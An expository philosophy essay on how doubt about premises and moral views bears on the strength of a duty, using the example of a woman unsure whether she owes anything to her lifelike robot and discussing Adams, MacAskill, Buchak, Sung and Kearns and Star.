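The lower limit of 0.35 follows from a general result about valid arguments. The philosopher Ernest Adams was the first to recognise this result's importance. The *uncertainty* of a claim is 1 minus its probability, and the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The owner's premises have uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.05, which add up to 0.65, so the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.35.

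If the two premises of a valid argument have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.7. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains why with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. The matches stand for the probabilities of the premises, and their overlap stands for the probability that both premises are true. If you lay both matches lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7, because their combined length is 1.7 and the box has room for only 1. The conclusion is true whenever both premises are, so its probability must be at least as large as the overlap. With a third premise, you can treat the first two as a single claim and repeat the reasoning.

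Adams's result gives only a lower limit on the conclusion's probability. The owner could have other evidence that makes her almost certain of the duty, and 0.35 would still be a correct lower limit.

The result also holds only if the argument is valid. In Edgington's example, if you are 90 per cent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John on a test, and 80 per cent sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, you must be at least 70 per cent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if you are equally sure that Mary will beat John at tennis and that John will beat Sue, you can have any level of confidence that Mary will beat Sue, because three players can each beat one of the others. Someone who doubts that a conclusion follows should add "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion" as another premise. If the owner's uncertainty about this added premise were 0.1,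 her lower limit would fall from 0.35 to 0.25.

Small doubts can add up in a long argument. The standard example is a lottery with a million tickets. It is almost certain that ticket 1 won't win, almost certain that ticket 2 won't win, and so on, but it is false that no ticket will win. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state that if an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion really can be as uncertain as the sum allows. Here are the figures for an argument with twenty essential premises:

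| Probability of each premise | Lowest possible probability of the conclusion | Probability that all twenty are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 |

A reader could find each step of the second argument very convincing and still have no guarantee that the conclusion is even slightly probable. The last column is more favorable to that argument because it assumes that the steps are independent. Adams and Levine point out that logic alone doesn't justify this assumption.

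An argument is safer if its conclusion doesn't depend on every premise being true. If 629 out of 1,000 people in a telephone survey say they are Democrats, it would be rash to conclude that *exactly* 629 of them are, since one wrong answer would make that false. It is much safer to conclude that at least 600 are, because this doesn't depend on any particular answer. Similarly, the claim that people are reluctant to hurt lifelike robots could still hold if one of the studies behind it turned out to be flawed.

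### How doubt can make a duty more likely

So far, more doubt about an argument has meant a less probable duty. The opposite happens when the argument is *against* the duty.

If existing robots aren't conscious and nobody can wrong a thing that isn't conscious, as Joanna Bryson claims, the owner owes her robot nothing. The owner can have a duty to the robot only if Bryson's argument fails.

Suppose the owner is 0.9 confident that Bryson's argument is sound, and thinks that if it isn't, there is a 0.2 chance that she owes the robot something. Her credence in a duty to the robot should be 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. She then reads some philosophy of mind and becomes less sure that anyone can tell what is conscious. Her confidence in the argument falls to 0.6, so her credence in the duty should rise to 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. That is four times what it was, even though she has heard no argument *for* the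 duty and still thinks that Bryson is probably right.

A duty to the robot would be four times as likely whatever figure she had used instead of 0.2, as long as that figure stayed the same. It might change, because her reason for doubting the argument can also affect how likely the duty is if the argument fails. If she has come to suspect that robots like hers are conscious, the 0.2 should probably go up. If she has decided instead that forests can be wronged without being conscious, she has a reason to reject Bryson's second claim, but perhaps not much reason to think she owes a robot anything.

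Ord and colleagues discuss a parallel case, in which a report claims that a catastrophe is impossible. The report shows at most that the catastrophe is impossible if its argument is sound, so a reader who isn't certain the argument is sound should usually give the catastrophe some probability. They consider the objection that extra uncertainty might just as well lower that probability. In general it might, but an estimate close to zero has hardly any room to fall. They add that doubt should, conversely, lower estimates close to one.

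Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, describes an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning at more than 999,999,999 in a billion. Even with no other information, Alexander would be much less confident than that, because the model may be wrong. One commenter replied that doubting a model doesn't always make you less confident in its prediction, because you may already have had other strong reasons to believe that prediction. Doubting the model moves you back towards what you would think without it.

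This explains both of the owner's cases. A sound argument for a duty would make the duty certain, so doubting the argument can lower her credence in the duty but never raise it. Doubting an argument against the duty can raise her credence but never lower it, because that argument would rule out the duty if it were sound.

Her credences in opposing arguments also have to be consistent. Her friend's argument requires the robot to be able to suffer, and Bryson's requires it not to be conscious, so they can't both be sound. If she gives Bryson's argument a credence of 0.9, she can give her friend's at most 0.1. Someone who found each argument "about 70 per cent convincing" would have made a mistake.

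An objection to an argument for a duty is different from an argument against the duty. If Smids is right about the robot's yelp, Danaher's argument from behaviour fails, but the robot could still matter morally for some other reason. If Bryson's argument is sound, the robot could not matter morally for any reason.

No argument that we owe nothing to vacuum cleaners is completely certain, but the probability of a duty to them can still be very low, because it also depends on what one should think if the argument fails. If the owner is 0.9 confident in an argument that nobody can wrong a vacuum cleaner, and thinks there would be only a one in a thousand chance of a duty to it if that argument failed, the duty has a probability of one in ten thousand.

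### Several arguments for the same duty

Suppose the owner hears two arguments for treating her robot well. She thinks they are independent and gives each a 0.4 chance of being sound. The chance that both are unsound is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so the chance that at least one is sound is 0.64. She can be fairly confident of the duty even though she thinks each argument is probably unsound.

Yanal (1991), in *Dependent and Independent Reasons*, calls this way of combining reasons the "ordinary sum". In his example, one reason gives a conclusion a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.4. The first leaves 0.7 in doubt, and the second removes 40% of that doubt, or 0.28, so together they give the conclusion a probability of 0.58.

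Yanal contrasts independent reasons with premises that need each other. "She is in the kitchen or the study" and "she isn't in the kitchen" together prove that she is in the study, and it would be absurd to treat them as two separate and rather weak reasons. He proposes that premises belong to one argument when together they support the conclusion by more than the ordinary sum of their separate support. Not everyone accepts this test, and Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, call the matter "a problem unsolved" in their subtitle.

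However one draws the distinction, it makes a large difference to the owner's arithmetic. The indirect argument is sound only if both its premises are true, so she should combine their probabilities, 0.4 and 0.95, into 0.38. If she mistook the premises for independent arguments, she would get 0.97.

Two real arguments may also fail together if they share a premise. Suppose the friend offers a second argument: anyone who takes in a creature that can suffer is responsible for treating it well, the robot can suffer, and the owner took it in. Both of the friend's arguments rely on the robot's ability to suffer. Suppose the owner gives that premise a probability of 0.5 and each argument's moral premise 0.8, so that each argument has a 0.4 chance of being sound. If the moral premises are independent of each other and of the shared premise, the chance that at least one argument is sound is 0.5 ×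 (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), or 0.48. The second argument adds 0.08, whereas an independent one would add 0.24. However many more arguments the friend based on the robot's suffering, the chance that at least one was sound would never exceed 0.5.

Two arguments for the same conclusion can support it more strongly when they come from rival moral theories than when they are independent. One argument might assume that only rational beings can be wronged, and the other that anything that suffers can be wronged. They can't both be sound, so if each has a 0.4 chance of being sound, the chance that one of them is sound is 0.8, compared with 0.64 if they were independent.

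The indirect argument is therefore more useful to the friend than another argument about suffering, because it could be sound even if the robot feels nothing. But it supports a duty owed to people, while the friend's argument supports a duty owed to the robot. Combining the two arguments gives the probability that the owner has *some* duty not to mistreat the robot regularly. It doesn't show which duty she has, and one could be much stronger than the other.

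The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined arguments in a similar way when people feared that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would swallow the Earth. They argued that any such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't evaporate, dangerous ones would have to lose their electric charge quickly, which seems impossible under known physics. And if they could lose it, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues think this makes the case for safety significantly stronger. But even three arguments can justify only so much confidence. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The chance that all three arguments contain mistakes is surely much larger than that.

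### Where the figures could come from

To arrive at a figure like 0.4 for a scientific claim, the owner can start from how often scientists make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even those rates understate how many papers are flawed, because many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

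These rates are a reason not to be too confident in any single study of robots. They are little help with the factual premise of the indirect argument, since Flattery knows of no study that tests it. The owner has to judge how closely robots resemble animals or video games, and another sensible person could easily say 0.2 or 0.6.

It is even harder to estimate how likely a moral premise is to be true. A philosopher who thinks an argument is unsound usually publishes a reply, as Smids did to Danaher, but the argument's author may never agree, so there is no count of failed moral arguments to start from. The owner can still test a moral premise against cases and take account of disagreement. If philosophers who know the arguments well can't agree on whether behaviour is good enough evidence of a robot's pain, she would need an unusual reason to be 0.95 confident either way.

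Edgington accepts that people's degrees of belief are rarely precise, and treats exact numbers as a useful idealisation. She advises trusting only results that would still hold if the numbers changed slightly. But she thinks we need degrees, and can't just sort people into those who believe a claim, disbelieve it or do neither. Two sailors may both believe that there won't be a storm, but one takes his boat out because he is virtually certain, and the other stays ashore because he thinks a storm only slightly less likely than not.

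The owner can follow this advice by varying her figures. Suppose her credence in the factual premise of the indirect argument could reasonably range from 0.2 to 0.6, and the chance of the duty if the argument fails from 0 to 0.2. If she keeps her credence in the moral premise at 0.95 and treats the premises as independent, her credence in the duty could range from 0.19 to about 0.66. She shouldn't rely on either digit of 0.44, but she can say that the duty is far from certain and much too likely to ignore.

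Her figures for Bryson's argument are more sensitive to her original confidence. If that had been 0.95 instead of 0.9, the probability of a duty to the robot would have started at 0.01, and the fall to 0.6 would have made the duty eight times as likely instead of four. Hardly anyone can tell whether they are 90 or 95 per cent sure of a philosophical argument, so she can trust the direction of the change much more than its size.

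## Should a duty be discounted in proportion to one's doubt?

The owner has a credence of 0.44 in the duty that the indirect argument supports, but she can't tell from this how much effort the duty requires of her. An obvious suggestion is that it should count for 44 per cent of what it would if she were certain of it.

Roughly speaking, people treat a duty as weaker the more they doubt the facts it depends on. Suppose a woman is about to put a cardboard box out for the rubbish lorry, and thinks there is a one in five chance that the neighbour's kitten has crawled into it. She should look inside, even if she misses her bus. If the chance were one in ten thousand, she could probably catch the bus without looking. Philosophers who think that duties shrink with doubt want to treat doubts about morality in the same way.

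### Averaging over moral views

Their rule uses the idea of *choiceworthiness*. The choiceworthiness of an option on a moral view is how strong the reasons for choosing it would be if that view were correct. The *expected choiceworthiness* of the option is its average choiceworthiness on all the views a person takes seriously, weighted by her credence in each:

**expected choiceworthiness = (credence in view 1 × choiceworthiness on view 1) + (credence in view 2 × choiceworthiness on view 2) + …**

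One rule is to multiply an option's value on each moral view by one's credence in that view, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, write this total as Σ c(t) × t(a), where c(t) is the credence in a moral view t, t(a) is the value of the act a on that view, and the credences must add up to 1. Ted Lockhart defended a version of the rule in his 2000 book, and Sung, in *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximising Expected Choiceworthiness*, counts Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli among its later defenders. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend it at book length in *Moral Uncertainty*.

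Suppose the owner has a credence of 0.2 that shoving her robot is a wrong of weight 50, and a credence of 0.8 that it doesn't matter. Shoving the robot then scores 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 0, or −10, while leaving it alone scores 0. The difference of 10 is the strength of her duty, given her doubt. She should put up with 9 units of inconvenience to avoid shoving the robot, but not 11. If her credence that shoving it is wrong rose to 0.4, her duty would be twice as strong.

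MacAskill and colleagues support the rule with a case about a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human being named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Susan gives Anne the whole vial, Anne will survive with a disability that halves her welfare. If she gives it all to Charlotte, Charlotte will recover completely. If she splits it, both will survive at slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan is certain that she should add up the welfare of everyone who counts, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human being's.

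If death is 0 and full health is 100, her options look like this:

| Option | Value if only Anne's welfare counts | Value if both count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan can be certain that splitting the drug is slightly wrong, because it falls short of the best option by 1 point on one view and by 2 on the other. But if she gives the whole vial to either patient, there is an even chance that she falls short by 50. Her position is like that of the doctor with three drugs in Frank Jackson's example, except that Susan knows what each dose will do and is unsure only about morality. Anything but splitting the drug seems reckless, and the rule explains why.

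Susan doesn't need precise credences to reach this answer. With these figures, splitting the drug has the highest average whenever her credence that both patients count equally is between about 0.02 and 0.96. The weight she gives to Charlotte's welfare rises steadily with that credence, but what she should do stays the same over nearly the whole range.

Discounting a duty in proportion to one's doubt is different from dividing one's resources in proportion to it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who give to every charity recommended by a moral view they find at all credible, in proportion to their credence in that view. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. But a donor who followed the averaging rule would usually give everything to the charity with the highest average, even if it was only just ahead, because each extra pound would do slightly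 more expected good there. Kaczmarek and his co-authors find proportional giving attractive, and note that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. Someone who shares their intuition has some reason to doubt the averaging rule, at least for dividing money.

### Why treat moral doubt like factual doubt?

MacAskill and colleagues also argue for the rule more directly. In their example, Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a question of fact, or about what makes something a person in the morally relevant sense.

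If factual doubt weakened a duty in proportion to the doubt and moral doubt worked differently, it could be extremely important for Sophie to find out which kind of doubt she had before she ordered dinner. She might even have to spend a lot of time and money finding out. MacAskill and his co-authors think this would be bizarre. Harman, who believes that Bob's doubt about teaching his daughter to drive is irrelevant to what he should do, would presumably have to accept this implication.

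Many people are in Sophie's position about robots. The owner knew she doubted whether her robot could suffer, and her neighbour knew he doubted whether a machine's suffering matters. Someone who just thinks "it probably doesn't count, but it might" may not be able to separate these doubts, and it would be strange if she had to separate them before she could work out how to treat the robot.

Averaging over moral views makes sense even though the basic truths of morality aren't a matter of chance, because the probabilities in the rule describe how confident a person is. If a chimpanzee's welfare counts, it couldn't have failed to count, but someone unsure whether it counts can still have a credence of 0.5 that it does. The same is true in mathematics. The thousandth digit of π couldn't have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is 7,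 and should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is.

These arguments are good reasons to treat moral doubt like factual doubt, if moral doubt counts at all, but they don't establish that averaging is the right way to handle either.

### How much depends on credence

Under the averaging rule, the strength of a duty depends as much on the stakes as on one's confidence. Suppose the owner is 0.9 confident that she ought to return a library book on time, a duty that would have weight 10. She is also 0.1 confident that wiping her robot's memory would be gravely wrong, which would give her a duty of weight 90 not to do it. Multiplying confidence by weight gives both duties a strength of 9, even though she is nine times as confident in the first.

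The strengths of the two duties are not equally stable, though. If she becomes 0.05 more confident in each duty, the first rises to 9.5 and the second to 13.5. A small error in her credence makes a large difference when the possible wrong is grave, and people are no better at telling a credence of 0.1 from one of 0.15 when the stakes are high.

The credence to multiply by is also her credence in the duty, which isn't the same as her credence in any one argument for it. Suppose she is half sure of an argument for a duty of weight 50, and thinks that if it fails there is still a 0.2 chance of a duty of weight 5 on other grounds. The strength of her duty is then 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 5, or 25.5. If the other grounds also supported a duty of weight 50, it would be 30. Being half sure of the argument therefore gives her exactly half the duty only if she would have no chance of a duty were the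 argument to fail.

It also assumes that there are no reasons against the duty. Joanna Bryson worries that people who are kind to robots have less care left for other people. If the owner has a credence of 0.5 in this, and thinks it would be a reason of weight 8 against fussing over her robot, she has to subtract 4 from the weight of her duty to be kind to it. A duty worth 10 after discounting would fall to 6. In other cases, the subtraction could leave her with a duty to do the opposite.

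The simplest way to apply this to robots is to weight moral concern by the probability that they are sentient. Kai Chan proposed this approach for other organisms in 2011. In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), Jeff Sebo discusses a similar principle, under which we multiply the probability that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. He thinks this is more plausible than treating every being whose sentience is in doubt as if it felt nothing.

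If a dog's pain has a weight of 50, and there is a 0.2 chance that the robot feels the same pain when its owner shoves it, the robot's possible pain has a weight of 10. The owner may also be unsure how much the robot would feel. Suppose that, if it is sentient, it is equally likely to feel as much as a dog or a tenth as much. The average weight of its pain if it is sentient is then 27.5, and multiplying this by 0.2 gives 5.5. An advantage of the proposal is that people can decide how to treat robots, lobsters and insects without first settling where sentience begins. The owner still needs an estimate of the probability, and for the robot's yelp that estimate depends on the dispute between Danaher and Smids.

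### Being cautious about doing wrong

Averaging isn't the only way to take probabilities into account. Many sensible people would refuse to bet £1,000 on a coin toss, though on average they would lose nothing. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that it can be rational to give the worse outcomes of a gamble extra weight in this way.

Her approach is to start with the worst outcome and add an amount for the chance of doing better. Someone who averages multiplies the possible improvement by its probability, while a cautious person multiplies it by a smaller number, such as the square of the probability.

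The owner has a 0.2 credence that shoving the robot is a wrong of weight 50. The worst outcome is −50, and there is a 0.8 chance of an outcome 50 better than that. Averaging gives −50 + 0.8 × 50 = −10. If she is cautious and squares the 0.8, the result is −50 + 0.64 × 50 = −18. Her duty then has a strength of 18 instead of 10, although her credence and the stakes are the same.

Here is how the two rules compare for other credences:

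| Credence in a duty of weight 50 | Strength if one averages | Strength if one squares the probability of the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 49.5 |

Under the cautious rule, doubt still weakens a duty, but small doubts barely do. A duty you are 90 per cent sure of keeps 99 per cent of its full strength, and one you are 50 per cent sure of keeps 75 per cent.

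MacAskill and colleagues are open to a rule like this. They think people should be cautious about moral doubt if and only if they should be equally cautious about factual doubt, and they leave open whether people should be cautious about either. That is reasonable, because their main claim is that the two kinds of doubt are alike. But somebody could then accept everything they say about Susan and Sophie and still deny that a duty shrinks in proportion to doubt.

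A cautious person also has to decide what to be cautious about. Suppose the house is on fire, and the owner can save either a real dog or five robots. Saving the dog has a weight of 50. Saving each robot also has a weight of 50 if it can suffer, and she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it can. The robots are all the same model, so either all five can suffer or none can. The average weight of saving them is 0.2 × 250, or 50, so the two options are tied on the averaging rule.

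If she is cautious about how much good she will do, she should save the dog. Saving it is certain to do 50 units of good, whereas squaring the probability reduces the robots' score to 250 × 0.04, or 10.

But she could instead be cautious about how wrong her choice might be. If she saves the dog, she has a 0.2 chance of doing 200 units less good than she could have. If she saves the robots, she has a 0.8 chance of doing 50 units less. If she squares the probability of the better outcome in each case and gives the remaining weight to the loss, the penalty is 72 for saving the dog and 48 for saving the robots, so she should save the robots.

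Most people would probably save the dog. Yet the second kind of caution best fits the reason for the figure of 18, which was that one should take special care not to do something gravely wrong. Anyone who wants a cautious rule for the robot's shove should check that they can also accept what it implies in the fire case.

### Do different moral views share a scale?

Averaging over moral views requires putting their values on a single scale. Susan's calculation assumed that a point on one view was worth the same as a point on the other. Sung describes the common objection that rival moral theories don't seem to share any scale. A utilitarian might say that a certain lie is wrong because it makes someone slightly less happy, while a follower of Kant might say it is wrong because it fails to respect a rational being. It isn't obvious how much lost happiness that disrespect is equivalent to, and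 neither theory includes a way to convert between them.

Some moral views may only rank the options from best to worst, without implying how much better one is than another. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) therefore apply the rule only when the views in question do imply such amounts and the amounts can be compared between views. Otherwise there is no average to maximise, so MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule only as a default.

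When moral views only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating the views like voters. Their preferred method gives an option points for each other option it beats on a view, weighted by credence in that view. This would not help Susan. If only Anne counts, giving her the whole vial beats two options, splitting it beats one and giving it all to Charlotte beats none. If both patients count equally, the order is reversed, so with equal credences all three options get the same score. The case for splitting the drug depends on how close it comes to being best on each view, and a ranking doesn't show that.

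If the views do assign amounts to the options but share no scale, MacAskill and his co-authors would rescale them so that the amounts are equally spread out on each view. The spreads in Susan's case are already almost equal, so splitting the drug still ranks first. For the robot's owner, however, equalising the spreads over only the options at hand would be a bad idea, because a view on which shoving the robot is a trivial wrong would then have as much influence, for the same credence, as a view on which it is a grave one.

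It would be better to look for something the views have in common. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the right way to compare moral theories depends on their content, including the deeper claims that justify their values. Susan's two views differ only about Charlotte and agree about how much Anne's welfare matters, so Anne's welfare can serve as the unit for both. Similarly, the neighbour is sure how bad it is to hurt a dog and unsure only whether a robot's suffering matters in the same way, so he can measure both possibilities against a dog's suffering.

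When we average over moral possibilities, the choice of unit can make an enormous difference. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* gives an example in which improving a chicken's life has, with equal probability, either 1 per cent of the value of improving a human being's or almost none. If we measure value in human units, the chicken's average value is 0.005, so helping 200 chickens is as good as helping one person. If we use chicken units instead, with the same possibilities and probabilities, the person is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number. The average is then astronomical too, and no realistic number of chickens could outweigh one person.

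The natural reply is to choose a unit that one is not in doubt about. If the owner knows roughly how bad a dog's pain is, and all her uncertainty is about the robot, she should keep the value of the dog's pain fixed. This seems right for her and for Susan. It would not work for someone who was also unsure why pain matters, because she might have nothing to keep fixed.

When there is some reason to use a particular scale but no certainty about it, one can check whether a different scale would change the answer. In Susan's case, splitting the drug has the highest average as long as a point on the view that both patients count equally is worth between about 1/48 of a point and about 24 points on the other view, so she can be very unsure of the exchange rate and still know what to do. The choice of scale matters more for the robot's owner, because doubling the weight of the possible wrong to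 her robot would also double the strength of her duty. The averaging rule works well for doubt about whether the robot belongs in the same moral category as dogs, but not nearly as well for a choice between Kant's whole theory and a utilitarian one.

### Doubts about other questions

Another difficulty is that we may not be able to work out the strength of one duty on its own. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but isn't sure. The risotto is better if animal welfare has moral value and no worse if it doesn't, so even a small credence that it does seems enough to settle what she should order.

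But suppose the choice is between risotto and chicken from a farm where the birds live well. Farmers breed roughly as many chickens as people buy, so if nobody bought them, those birds would never exist. Some philosophers think it is good to bring happy beings into existence. If Jane has some credence in that view too, she has a possible moral reason to order the chicken, and the risotto is no longer at least as good on every view she takes seriously. Her views about how we should treat animals may not have changed at all.

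The same thing can happen with robots. Suppose the owner is thinking of buying a second one and has a credence of 0.2 that it could suffer. If it could, it might suffer in ways she would never notice, and she counts this as a reason of weight 50 against buying it. Discounting by her credence reduces that weight to 10. But a robot that can suffer can perhaps enjoy itself too. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that it is good to create a being that enjoys its life, and thinks that, if it is good, this is a reason of weight 60 to buy the robot. This adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 60, or 6, in favour of buying it. The overall reason against buying it falls from 10 to 4, though her credence that it could suffer is still 0.2.

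MacAskill and colleagues complain that philosophers have applied moral uncertainty to practical questions too simplistically. They don't blame the averaging rule, because one can always include the other questions in the sum. That is a fair reply to anyone who says the rule gives the wrong answers. But if the other questions have to be included, the friend can't tell the owner how strong her duty is just by giving her an argument and getting her to agree that it has a 0.2 chance of being sound. The owner would first have to consider what else she believes that bears on the choice. In practice she could leave out most of it, just as she can decide whether to look for the kitten without settling every question about cats, but she can't be sure in advance which questions are safe to leave out.

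Doubt about how much weight to give one's own interests matters in almost every case. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries ought to give a large part of their income to those in extreme poverty, and that failing to do so is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Most people who hear the argument aren't convinced, but they should think there is some chance he is right. Since nobody thinks it is wrong to give the money, it might seem to follow that they should all give it.

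MacAskill and his co-authors reply that this ignores the possibility that, if Singer is wrong, a person has more reason to spend the money on herself or her family, which would make giving it away a mistake. They then try to estimate how confident a person has to be in Singer's argument before she should give. Using a figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell, they put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. They think it would be wrong to refuse to pay this even to prevent a one in ten chance of a child drowning. So if Singer is right, keeping the money is at least ten times as bad as giving it away would be if he is wrong, and anyone with a credence of 0.1 or more in his view should give. They are much less sure about paying $3,200 to prevent a one in a hundred chance, so someone whose credence is below 0.01 can perhaps keep the money.

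The estimate is admittedly rough, but it shows how the rule could determine how much a person must sacrifice as well as what a duty outweighs. The estimate also makes the rule less demanding than it first appeared.

They have another answer to people who think the averaging rule demands too much. If an argument for a duty seems too demanding, that is a reason to have less credence in it, so holding the same thing against the rule would count it twice. Sung disagrees, because we have intuitions about what a person ought to do when she is unsure about morality, as well as intuitions about what morality itself requires. Someone can use the first kind to judge the rule and the second kind to judge Singer's argument without counting anything twice. Sung seems right, since we would certainly reject a rule for uncertain people if it told them to do the impossible, even if we had already rejected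 every moral theory that did so.

Sung also thinks including people's own interests creates a new problem. Suppose you could save two people from a burning building, but only by giving up your life. Nearly everyone thinks you would be permitted to do this but not required to. If your interests weigh enough that staying outside has the highest average, the rule forbids you to go in. Otherwise it requires you to go in, unless the two options tie exactly, in which case you are free to choose.

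Sung's solution is to let people choose how much weight their own interests get. These interests can then make it permissible to refuse a sacrifice but can never make it wrong to accept one. Sung admits that this version still doesn't allow for every act that goes beyond duty. But it gives a plausible answer if the owner's robot breaks down in a way that might be painful for it and the repair would cost her a month's wages. She could be permitted to pay without being required to, and she couldn't work out whether to pay from her credence alone.

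## Is being unsure of a duty the same as having a weak duty?

The owner has promised to return her neighbour's ladder on Saturday, though he won't need it until spring. She is certain she ought to keep the promise, but the duty has a weight of only 9. She is also thinking of wiping her robot's memory to fix the way it walks. As before, she has a credence of 0.1 that this would be a wrong of weight 90, so the averaging rule gives her duty not to wipe the memory a strength of 9, the same as her duty to return the ladder.

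Even so, she already knows all she needs to know about the ladder, whereas it would make sense to find out more about the robot before she wipes anything.

Smith (2002), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation*, distinguishes the *certitude* of a moral judgement from its *importance*. Certitude is how sure a person is of the judgement, or her credence in it. Importance is how much the thing matters according to the judgement. The owner's judgement about the ladder has high certitude and low importance, while her suspicion about the robot has low certitude and high importance.

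Smith's third term, *robustness*, means how stable a person's certitude is when she gets new information or thinks further. Suppose the neighbour also has a credence of 0.1 that wiping the robot's memory would be gravely wrong. He has taught philosophy of mind for thirty years, and another article would hardly change his credence. The owner first thought about the question yesterday, and a good article could change hers to 0.4 or 0.01. They are equally sure and think the same amount is at stake, but his judgement is more robust.

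Smith thinks certitude and importance should each affect how strongly a rational person is motivated. As Lenman (2003) puts it in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, great confidence about something minor should sometimes outweigh faint confidence about something major, and sometimes be outweighed by it. The averaging rule allows both outcomes. If the possible wrong to the robot had a weight of 200, the owner's faint suspicion would outweigh her promise, but at a weight of 20 the promise would win.

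### Are reasons just evidence?

Kearns and Star (2009) come close to equating confidence with strength. In *Reasons as Evidence*, they hold that a fact is a reason for you to do something if and only if it is evidence that you ought to do it. On their view, the more the fact raises the probability that you ought to do it, the stronger the reason.

In one of their examples, you find your friend John in the street with his foot stuck under the wheel of his car. You have promised to meet someone else in two minutes. John's pain is both a reason to help him and evidence that you ought to. Your promise is also both a reason to hurry on and evidence that you ought to, but it is much weaker evidence.

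Kearns and Star argue that this is no coincidence. People often work out what they ought to do by considering the reasons for and against, which would be miraculous if those reasons weren't evidence about the answer. Reasons for belief are evidence too, and we seem to use the word "reason" in the same sense for both. We can say that the wet ground is a reason to believe it is raining and to take an umbrella, without repeating "a reason". The theory also explains what the weight of a reason is, while philosophers who say only that a heavier reason "counts more strongly in favour" of an act haven't explained very much.

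Suppose the robot's whimper raises the probability that the owner ought not to shove it from 0.05 to 0.2. On this theory, the whimper is a real reason not to shove the robot, even if the robot turns out to feel nothing. If the owner learns that the designers programmed the whimper, and the probability falls to 0.08, the whimper becomes a weaker reason. But the programming is not a reason *to* shove the robot. Kearns and Star (2013) welcome cases like this in *Weighing Reasons*, a reply to critics. If Stephen is in pain but doesn't mind it, his indifference weakens Daniel's reason to give him painkillers without being a reason to withhold them.

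The theory uses the probability that the evidence supports, so the owner can't strengthen her reasons by watching a sad film that makes her more confident. There can also be evidence that she doesn't have. If John's building contains a time bomb that nobody knows about, Kearns and Star say that there is a reason for him to leave, but he doesn't *have* that reason. Similarly, if something in the robot's circuits is evidence that it suffers, there might be a reason not to shove it that its owner doesn't have.

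Many philosophers object that evidence only indicates what we ought to do, whereas reasons make it so. If a reliable newspaper reports a famine, the report is evidence that you ought to give to Oxfam, but surely your reason to give is the famine, not the newspaper. Kearns and Star reply that someone who reads the report and gives nothing may be acting wrongly even if the report is mistaken, so the report may be a reason in itself. They add that even starvation only indicates that people are badly off, since it might be pleasant in some very strange possible world. The reply about the newspaper is reasonable if "ought" is evidence-relative, but less convincing if the question is what you objectively ought to do, because you have no objective duty to relieve a famine that isn't happening.

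### Brunero's counterexamples

John Brunero has tried to find reasons to do something that aren't evidence that you ought to do it, as well as evidence of this kind that isn't a reason. In a case that Kearns and Star discuss, you are choosing a Mother's Day present, and Dad would be happy if you bought something he saw in a catalogue, which is a reason to buy it. But whenever Dad likes a present, there is a weightier reason against buying it, so his liking this one makes it *less* likely that you ought to buy it.

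Kearns and Star reply that Dad's happiness may not be a reason if he likes the wrong presents because he is insensitive to what Mum wants. They also suggest judging the evidence against only part of what you know. If you leave out Dad's record, his liking the present does make it more likely that you ought to buy it. They think their best reply may be that his liking the present raises both the probability that you ought to buy it and the probability that you ought not to. Both can rise if it becomes less likely that buying it is merely permissible.

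This last reply is right about probability, but it fits the case badly. If Dad's approval guarantees a weightier reason against buying the present, it is hard to see how his approval could make it more likely that you ought to buy it.

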